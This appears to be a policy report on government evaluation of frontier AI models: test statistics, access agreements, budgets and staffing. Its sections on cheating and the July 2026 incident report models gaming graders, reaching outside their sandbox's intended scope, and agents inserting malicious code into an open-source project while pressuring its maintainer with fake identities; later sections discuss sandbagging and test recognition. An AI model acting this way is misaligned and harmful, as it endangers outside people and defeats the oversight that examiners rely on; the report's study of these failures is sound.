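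An examiner needs about 300 failures in a row to rule out a success rate above 1%. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so 300 attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $210,000.

The calculation also accounts only for chance. A model that needs 30 million tokens for a task will fail every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million, however often the examiner repeats the test. Faults in the test can have the same effect. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* analysed 6,390 records of test runs and found refusals and faults in tool use. A model that refuses to hack scores zero, as does one that does not know how, but someone who got past the refusal could still use the first model's skill.

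A single success shows that a model can do a task, but not how reliably. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at The Last Ones, which is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%.

### Cheating

A model's success on a test can also mislead if the model took a shortcut. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, defines "cheating" as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal in an unintended way. The term does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

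All five models in the study tried to cheat on AISI's cyber tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates, based on 475 runs of each model.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, the difference between any two of these models would have a margin of error of about 4 points. So the gap between the top and bottom of the table is probably real, but the three OpenAI models may not differ at all. AISI did not find that more capable models clearly tend to cheat more, and concluded that how a developer trains a model matters a good deal.

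To count attempts to cheat, AISI had another AI model read the record of each run. Staff checked this monitor against examples of cheating they had found by hand. It may still miss some attempts, so AISI treats the rates as minimums. The rates also include attempts that failed. AISI's staff review records by hand before publishing any capability result, and to their knowledge no undetected cheating has raised a published score.

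Asking models about their conduct is a poor substitute for this work. When AISI's staff asked them afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning that models wrote out as they worked often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases a model considered whether an action would count as cheating and then took it anyway. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the study because it did not have their full reasoning.

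In a November 2025 article for CAISI, Hamin and Edelman reported searching the centre's old test records for successful cheating. They distinguished "solution contamination", in which a model finds the answer, for example in an online walkthrough, from "grader gaming", in which it satisfies the scoring software without doing the task as intended. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, at least 0.3% of runs succeeded through cheating. The figure was at least 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, because models crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

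A share of 4.8% could reverse a close ranking if one model cheated more than another. In CAISI's DeepSeek comparison, for instance, Opus 4 and GPT-5 were 1.1 points apart on CVE-Bench. Hamin and Edelman advise examiners to read the records, close loopholes and state the rules clearly in each task. This takes time, which examiners often lack before a release. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

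### The July 2026 incident

In one case from AISI's study of cheating, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model persisted, even trying to reach AISI's testing systems from a service on the open internet. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage, and AISI later strengthened its systems. Four days after AISI published this account, agents in another cyber test began to act against outsiders.

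AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a test comparing an older simulated network with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most belonged to one sustained line of activity, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

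In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. A human reviewer noticed and refused. AISI found no harm, but said that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

No agent broke out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment that separates a test from AISI's other systems. AISI had published a benchmark in March that measures whether agents can escape from sandboxes, but these agents did not need to escape, because AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools. To measure the models' full ability, AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

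AISI concluded that the agents acted this way to complete the task. Some of the instructions mistakenly put the intended route off limits. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with such instructions. These errors do not explain every case, because in some runs agents acted against outsiders even though they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

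AISI also admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Its security staff noticed the activity through general monitoring of AISI's systems on 28 July, about three days after it began, and contained it within about an hour.

The incident also reduced the test's value as a measurement, because the 122 runs were not fully independent. One agent left messages, accounts and other material in public, and later agents found and used them.

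It is hard to tell how often this would happen elsewhere. XenoSpectrum reports that, by Anthropic's count, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). That rate applies to difficult and sometimes impossible tasks, with safeguards off. However, Anthropic had already disclosed an incident with the same model in a different hacking test and rated the two as similarly serious, so AISI's faulty instructions cannot be the whole explanation.

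### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. About two months after disclosing the incident, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) that it was resuming most of its testing. By then, with help from the NCSC, it had made the three changes it promised in August: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of how it designs them.

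Under the August plan, staff have to justify giving agents internet access instead of granting it by default. The new monitoring should be able to block an action as well as report it. AISI also planned extra checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. These would address both the error behind some of the July runs and the impossible task in the cheating study.

AISI described these changes as a first phase, and they apply to "most" testing rather than all of it. In August it had also said it was auditing past evaluations for similar unnoticed behaviour and intended to work with METR on an independent review. That review was still to come in late October, according to XenoSpectrum. Until METR publishes it, the public has to rely on accounts from AISI and the two developers, all of whom have a stake in how others judge the incident.

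Tighter controls on internet access may make the tests less realistic. A real attacker can use the internet, so a model tested without it may score lower than it would if an attacker were using it. But restricting access also stops models from looking up answers. Scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable, and a fall in a model's results could reflect only the new conditions.

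Others have drawn similar lessons. OpenAI said it would review outside testing of its models, including testers' requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a run, according to CyberScoop. In November the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments*, which advises organisations to limit agents' permissions and test their emergency shutdown procedures. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards, so by that standard telling AISI's agents not to deceive people would not have been enough.

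### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when its task or surroundings suggest that it is being tested. If it holds back its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, examiners will underestimate them. In 2025 AISI evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging. It is an even bigger problem when a model recognises a test of its conduct, because good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

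Hiding a test from an AI system is difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and worked out when some of AISI's research had taken place.

On 23 October, Anthropic and AISI (2026) each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did in the July incident. XenoSpectrum reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, and that newer models showed much less of the behaviour. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed, but AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test.

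These explanations have different consequences for anyone who uses the models. Suppose a newer model oversteps its task in 2% of test runs. If training is the reason, the rate may be similar in ordinary work, but if the model recognised the test, the 2% applies only to tests. Examiners could investigate by giving the model versions of the same task that vary in realism. A rate that rose with realism would be a clear warning, but an unchanged rate would be only mildly reassuring, since the model might have recognised every version.

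A model that believes it is being tested could also behave worse. In August, AISI could not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had treated the situation as fictional, and the early evidence was mixed. An agent that took the project's maintainer for a character in an exercise might treat people differently if it believed they were real. Examiners therefore cannot assume that a model will be careful merely because a mistake would have real consequences.

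The one practical finding from the analyses, according to XenoSpectrum, was that attacks were less common when a model recognised the harm early, but models that had begun an attack almost never stopped. Monitoring that can step in at the first sign of trouble is therefore much more useful than reviewing the records afterwards.

### Whether two teams get the same result

A second team's result can reveal errors that the first team missed, but examiners have to know how much disagreement to expect. In the earlier example of a test with 50 tasks, the standard error was about 5.7 points. If two teams each wrote 50 tasks of the same kind, their scores for one model could differ by about 16 points through chance alone. If they used the same 50 tasks and made ten attempts at each, the expected difference would be at most about 4 points. A gap larger than that would suggest that they had used different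 budgets, tools or scoring.

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network through which institutes from nine countries and the EU, including Japan, Kenya and Singapore, can compare their methods. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In July 2025 AISI reported on a joint exercise in testing agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. AISI said the exercise was meant to improve methods, which is a different aim from checking whether several teams get the same score. A year later, the network completed its first guidance on best practice.

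Repeating a test requires a detailed record of how the first team ran it. For the 2024 joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1, US AISI (2024) described its own method for the cyber tests, including the agent's design, the number and cost of attempts, the model's settings and the treatment of uncertainty. Changing these choices can produce different scores from the same model.

In the comparisons of Chinese models, for example, AISI and CAISI agreed on GLM-5.2's cyber ability, which they had measured with different tasks. Such agreement is more convincing than getting the same result by repeating one test, because different tests are less likely to share a flaw.

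One match on one subject is weak evidence. The network's members could get stronger evidence by separately testing the same open-weight model, with agreed tasks and an agreed token limit, without seeing one another's scores.

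## Access to unreleased models

Any institute can download and test GLM-5.2. To test an unreleased model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, examiners need the company's cooperation, and the company decides how much they can see. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes standards for access as fragmented and says AI companies set them ad hoc for different groups.

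### What an examiner may be given

An examiner with the least access can only send prompts to the finished product and read its replies. This is enough for testing safeguards, because an attacker would face the same ones, but it measures ability poorly because refusals lower the score. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 30 of the other 60. Its score is 30%, but if it could solve half of the refused tasks too, its true success rate would be 50%.

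Developers can avoid this problem by supplying a version with fewer safeguards. They may switch off the filters that monitor conversations, as OpenAI did for AISI's Zero Energy tests, or provide a model they have not trained to refuse. They can also show examiners the full reasoning a model writes as it works, which AISI lacked for two of the models in its study of cheating.

Examiners can learn things from internal documents that they cannot establish by testing the model, such as whether the developer trained it on the test tasks, how earlier versions behaved, and what managers knew when they approved a release. As with platform data, the company usually chooses which files to hand over.

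An examiner with the model's parameters can do much more, such as training the model further to see how quickly its refusals disappear. Further training can also expose sandbagging, since a model that deliberately fails a task may start to succeed after training on a few correct solutions. The examiner can also record the model's internal calculations and look for signs that it recognises a test, even if its written answers don't show this.

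Companies have good reason to guard the parameters, because anyone who stole them could copy the whole model and remove its safeguards. It is safer for examiners to work on the company's own computers, or for the company to do the training they request. The examiners then have to trust that the company followed their instructions.

### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the two companies, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

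The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers. On 5 May 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing its total to five major American developers. A spokesperson said that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

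NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the most detailed public account of the terms. The agreements cover testing before and after release, joint research and information sharing, and are meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements". Developers often provide CAISI with models that have reduced or no safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

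The agreements also support testing in classified settings. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested" there, but NIST's wording only allows for it. Classified testing lets examiners use secret information in the tasks they set models. For example, an examiner who knows of an unrepaired weakness in a military network could check whether a model finds it, which would be reckless on an ordinary cloud server. However, outsiders can't check the results.

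By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. It had published detailed results for only a few models, many of them Chinese. NIST's announcement does not state how many days before release a developer must provide a model, whether the developer may withhold one, or what happens if it disagrees with the examiners' findings. It also does not name a product that a company improved because of the tests.

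### The White House framework

President Trump created a second route to unreleased models on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of their cyber abilities. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

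The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give it to other trusted partners. That is long enough for many computer-based tests, such as AISI's four days of Zero Energy runs on GPT-6.2 Astra, but too short for an experiment like the eight-week laboratory trial with novices.

The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence for new models. But that same month, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*.

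On 26 June OpenAI said it was limiting the release of a new model at the administration's request. Hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). After these events, a developer might well doubt that it could safely decline a "voluntary" review. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

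Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to three people familiar with the discussions cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Only participating companies would see the details. It was unclear whether a foreign government could count as a trusted partner, a question that soon became important for AISI.

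### The refusal to release documents

Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or the public. Protect Democracy supports rigorous testing of frontier models but wants to know how the government makes these decisions.

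The government released 132 pages in mid-September. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for companies joining a government clearinghouse for software flaws, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the whole arrangement.

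On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cyber policy, refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The office did provide an index of the 30 records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises.

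| Records withheld | Pages | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
| Draft of the executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, commercial secrets |

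The first message went out the day before OpenAI announced its limited release and five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing partners for early access before they had finished the rules.

The government's reasons for secrecy are stronger for some records than for others. It said the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists, which a company could reasonably want to keep from its rivals. It is harder to see why all seven pages of the framework must stay secret, since the executive order had already outlined it. Officials could probably withhold the technical thresholds and still disclose how long a review lasts or whether a company can appeal, but they said they could not separate any part for release. In the court documents that Bot Mutiny reviewed, no judge had ruled on these claims.

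### The hold on British testing

AISI's access is also voluntary. The British government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and one with OpenAI that July. Both are short statements of intent to cooperate with AISI on research into models' abilities and security risks, and they create no legal duty to hand over a particular model. In three years of testing models before release, the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

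In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the company had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

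On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official also said that the models came from American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

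The security reason makes some sense. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, its maintainers need time to fix them, and every additional group with access to the model adds some risk of a leak. But AISI had handled such models before and works closely with the NCSC, which could use early results to warn British organisations. Those organisations run much of the same software as American ones, so a delay that gives the US time to repair its systems may leave Britain's exposed for longer.

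The claim that the policy was consistent is hard to reconcile with the record. If Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that AISI did not examine before release, then either the policy was new or AISI had previously been given access before release, even when American examiners had theirs first.

Even a short wait could have removed most of AISI's time for testing. If a developer finishes a model 40 days before its public release and both governments start at once, each has up to 40 days. If the US takes 30 days first, AISI has 10, or none if the developer brings the release forward by 10 days. AISI could still test the model after release, but the developer would already have chosen the safeguards for its release.

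On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, adds that representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment. The report does not explain the reversal or say whether AISI must still wait for the Americans to finish.

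The interruption lasted at least 32 days. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) described AISI's exclusion on 9 September, 32 days before the reversal. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. The best evidence that access returned is that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November before OpenAI released it.

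AISI had no legal power to demand access to Mythos 5.1, and the powers over foreign AI firms that ministers sought that October might have been only a limited help. An American company might still follow the wishes of the US government, which had recently forced Anthropic to disable two models, and contest a conflicting British demand in court.

### The EU's legal power

Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose AI model to evaluate it, so it relies less on companies' goodwill. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can carry out an evaluation when the documents supplied are not enough to show whether the company complies with the law, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can also appoint outside experts.

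The Commission can ask for access through the interface that customers use or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording could cover a version of the model without safeguards, and perhaps the model's parameters, although the article mentions neither. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

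The duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not demand access or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any demand for access. The power may still have had an effect, because the Act lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before demanding access, and a company that expects a demand may cooperate to avoid one.

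The AI Office can insist on examining a model that Europeans already use, but it would have a much weaker case for seeing one still in development. The Act mainly regulates models that a company places on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before then. AISI usually sees models before release, although it has no right to. If Anthropic offered a model only to American organisations, as it did with Mythos 5.1, the AI Office might have no claim to it.

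An American request to hold back a model that was already on sale in Europe would create a sharper conflict. A voluntary request from the White House would probably be a poor defence against an EU fine, because the company could have declined it, but a binding order would be a better defence.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some private examiners now have closer access than governments are known to have. On 15 October 2026, four days after the reported reversal, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

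OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

An evaluator with employee-like access can follow a model through its development instead of first seeing it a few days before release. If a test shows that the model cheats, for instance, the evaluator may be able to find out whether staff already knew and what they did about it. A government tester with access only to the model can establish that it cheats, but would have to ask the company what its staff knew and did.

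Anthropic compared METR's staff to examiners who work inside banks. The comparison fits their daily work better than their legal position. A bank examiner works for the state and the bank cannot end the inspection, whereas Anthropic invited METR's staff and could presumably withdraw the invitation. The same is true of OpenAI's assessors, whose agreed scope also lets the company keep some subjects off limits.

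| Examiner | Basis for access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Most terms and results are unpublished |
| AISI | Voluntary agreements | Developers can withhold a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 |
| EU AI Office | AI Act, with fines for refusal | Weak claim to models not yet on the EU market |
| METR at Anthropic | Invitation from the company | Covers six people; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
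| OpenAI's four assessors | Agreements with the company | Agreed scope; OpenAI can redact and request delays |

Private evaluators' clearest advantage over CAISI is their right to publish. If METR's staff find a serious problem at Anthropic, the company cannot stop them from reporting it, whereas the public may never learn what most of CAISI's first 40 evaluations found. Governments have an advantage in designing tests, because they can use classified knowledge of weapons and unpatched software flaws. METR could learn that a developer's own biology tests were careless, but it might need a government laboratory to find out what the model could do.

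## Staff, pay and budgets

Access to a model is of little use to a government without staff who can test it. AISI employs more than 100 technical staff, while the US centre has only $10 million a year. By contrast, the European Commission spent far less on supervising platforms in 2025 than the platforms had paid it for that work.

### People and money

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had about 200 staff in June 2026, over 100 of them technical, according to *Director AISI*, its notice seeking a new head. The others work on policy, operations and national security. AISI's parent ministry, DSIT, gave it £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year (DSIT, 2025). To "maintain current operations", the ministry planned £60 million a year for the following four years, a 9% cut before inflation.

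The EU's figures are harder to interpret. Kroet reported in *EU Commission ramping up digital platform enforcement* that 81 people worked on the DSA in 2024 and 127 in April 2025, with a target of 200 by the end of the year. Those totals include lawyers and policy officers as well as data scientists, so they are not comparable with AISI's count of technical staff. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts working time rather than people, and includes only tasks that the platforms pay for.

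| Unit | What the figure covers | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | All staff | About 200 | June 2026 | AI Security Institute |
| AISI | Technical staff | Over 100 | June 2026 | AI Security Institute |
| AISI | Budget from the UK government | £66 million | 2025/26 | DSIT |
| US centre | Budget from the US government | $10 million a year | November 2026 | ABC News |
| DSA enforcement | All staff | 81, then 127 | 2024, then April 2025 | Kroet |
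| DSA enforcement | Full-time equivalents paid for by platforms | About 138 | 2025 | European Commission |
| DSA enforcement | Spending paid for by platforms | €42.6 million | 2025 | European Commission |
| ECAT | Its part of that spending | €1 million | 2025 | European Commission |

ECAT's €1 million would pay for about eight contract staff for a year at the Commission's average cost. That sum may be only part of what ECAT spends, since the centre belongs to the Joint Research Centre. The Commission paid the EU's intellectual property office five times that sum for advice on infringements.

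AISI's budget is £330,000 per employee, more than twice its highest technical salary, so much of it must go on things other than pay, such as computing and research grants. In October 2026 the UK government promised AISI an extra £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If ministers spread that evenly over the three financial years to 2029/30, its planned budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million a year.

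The same Budget will also create a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit, which will look for AI systems operating outside their intended controls, and a £70 million centre for finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure (Koopman, 2026, *Budget 2026*). Both will probably compete with AISI for the kind of people who now test models' hacking skills there.

The US centre's yearly budget is about one-eighth of AISI's. If each employee cost $250,000 a year with overheads and the centre bought nothing else, it could employ 40 people. But it also has to pay for tests. At AISI's prices, one type of test on one model, running 70 cyber tasks 300 times each, would use about 2% of the centre's yearly budget.

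In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate appropriations law.

### The fee that platforms pay

The DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for their own supervision. Each year the Commission estimates the next year's supervision costs and divides them among the companies, largely according to their number of EU users. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income. A company that earned €40 billion would pay at most €20 million, and one that made a loss would pay nothing.

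The companies' fees for 2026 totalled €54.8 million. Funding the examiners through these fees protects them from cuts to the EU's general budget, but the companies can challenge the fees in court. At the end of March 2026, Meta, TikTok, Google, Amazon, Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat had a total of eleven such cases in progress.

In the first rulings, in September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the Commission decisions that had set the 2023 fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The court held that the Commission should have set out its method for counting users in a delegated act instead of in those individual decisions. A delegated act is a type of general rule that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The court let the fees stand temporarily so that the Commission could correct the procedure. Both cases are now under appeal.

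The European Commission reported that every company, including those that were suing, had paid by the deadline of 31 December 2025, so the dispute has not yet left the examiners short of money.

### Why the Commission spent less than it planned

The Commission had expected to spend €29.2 million of the fee on staff in 2025, but it spent €21.2 million, about 28% less. It says this was because new employees arrived later than expected.

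The numbers are consistent with that. The Commission's average cost per full-time post was about €153,000, so the unspent money would have paid for about 53 people for a year. The Commission recruited 80 people during 2025. If each had started eight months later than planned, the delay would account for the whole gap (80 × 8/12 ≈ 53). In 2024, according to Kroet, the Commission took on 51 people for DSA work and admitted that recruitment had taken longer than expected.

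The Commission's hiring ran late two years in a row, which is good evidence that it hires slowly, or at least more slowly than it forecasts, but weak evidence that specialists do not want the jobs. To show that, the Commission would have to publish how many qualified people applied for each data science post and how many turned down an offer. The total of 80 recruits could also hide a shortage of engineers, because it includes lawyers, communications officers and project managers, and 26 of the recruits went to the Commission's offices in member states instead of its digital department.

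Spending on contracts, software and other operating costs was also €7.6 million, or 26%, below the estimate. Hiring problems could explain this only indirectly, since a smaller team may also order less equipment and outside research. The Commission probably overestimated how fast the whole operation would grow. It will take the combined surplus of €15.7 million into account when estimating its 2027 costs.

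### How each government hires

British civil service posts normally go to the winner of an open competition. That was too slow for AISI, because AI specialists are used to starting work about a week after they apply, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The law lets the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it.

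In 2024 AISI asked the Commission for help, and the two tried out "Class Approvals". The Commission approves a type of role and a hiring process that includes technical and behavioural interviews, and AISI can then appoint a small number of people within those limits. The Commission monitors how AISI uses the approvals and publishes the exceptions it grants for senior posts. The Commission was satisfied enough to raise the ministry's allowance and offer the same approach to other organisations.

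The exemption probably did not shorten hiring to a week. AISI's September 2026 notice for technical staff listed up to six stages after the application, from an initial assessment to an interview with senior leaders.

It also meant less job security. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, advertised technical posts as "Temporary (not fair and open)", lasting 12 to 24 months. A specialist with a permanent job at a company would have had to give it up for at most two years' work, unless the employer agreed to lend them to the government and take them back afterwards, an arrangement known as a loan or secondment. Short contracts also mean constant recruitment. If AISI had 100 technical staff who each left after 24 months, it would have to replace an average of 50 a year to stay the same size.

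The European Commission relies on temporary staff too. Of the 138 full-time equivalents in 2025, about 92 were contract agents, 34 were permanent officials or temporary agents, and 12 were seconded national experts, who remain employed by their national administrations. A contract agent costs the Commission an average of €127,000 a year including overheads, compared with €238,000 for an official or temporary agent.

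EU staff rules generally limit contract agents in the Commission's departments to six years. That is much longer than AISI's early contracts, but DSA cases are also long. An engineer who joined when the Commission opened its investigation of X in 2023 might have to leave before the courts finish with the case. Even if all 92 contract agents stayed the full six years, the Commission would have to replace about 15 a year.

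US agencies can hire specialists on term appointments, which normally last one to four years. These suit researchers who want to work in government temporarily more than those who want a career there.

### What AISI pays

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives its full pay scale in *Misuse Red Team*, a September 2026 job notice for researchers and engineers who try to defeat models' safeguards.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total pay |
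|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance lets AISI pay far more than the normal salary for a civil service grade, and these posts also fall outside the government's pay framework for digital specialists. AISI's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary only. At level 7 this is worth about £21,600, which brings the package to £166,600. The same percentage of the whole salary would be about £42,000.

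Total pay has not risen since 2024, when AISI advertised level 4 posts from £85,000 and level 6 posts up to £135,000. The base salary for level 6 rose by £5,835 to £74,605, but the maximum allowance fell by the same amount, so staff at that level gained a slightly better pension and no extra pay. The top rate was already £145,000 in a 2025 notice reproduced in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*. At 3% annual inflation, a fixed salary loses almost 6% of its value in two years.

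Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI pays less than the private sector. A government has little room to close the gap, because it has to consider what its senior officials earn. The ministry offered up to £174,000 for a director general in charge of all its work on AI and emerging technology (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*). AISI's best-paid researchers already earn 83% of that. If a company offered one of them £300,000, the ministry could match it only by paying the researcher far more than the director general, who is several ranks higher.

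The obstacles to higher pay are therefore mostly rules and politics. If AISI's 100 technical staff earned an average of £110,000, raising their pay by half would cost £5.5 million a year before tax and pension contributions, or 9% of the £60 million planned for 2026/27. AISI could pay for that by spending less on computing or grants.

### Who leaves, and where they go

AISI's leadership has changed several times. Ollie Ilott, its former director, became the ministry's interim director general for AI in August 2025. Adam Beaumont, previously the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, then served as interim director. In June 2026 AISI advertised for a permanent director to lead it jointly with a chief research officer. By the end of November it had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

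AISI has also lost senior scientists. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined. In *Reflections on AISI* he called the job his favourite to date, but said he was leaving to return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He planned to start a nonprofit there for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. AISI also lists Yarin Gal as a former research director, and in October 2026 it was inviting expressions of interest in a post with that title.

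Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

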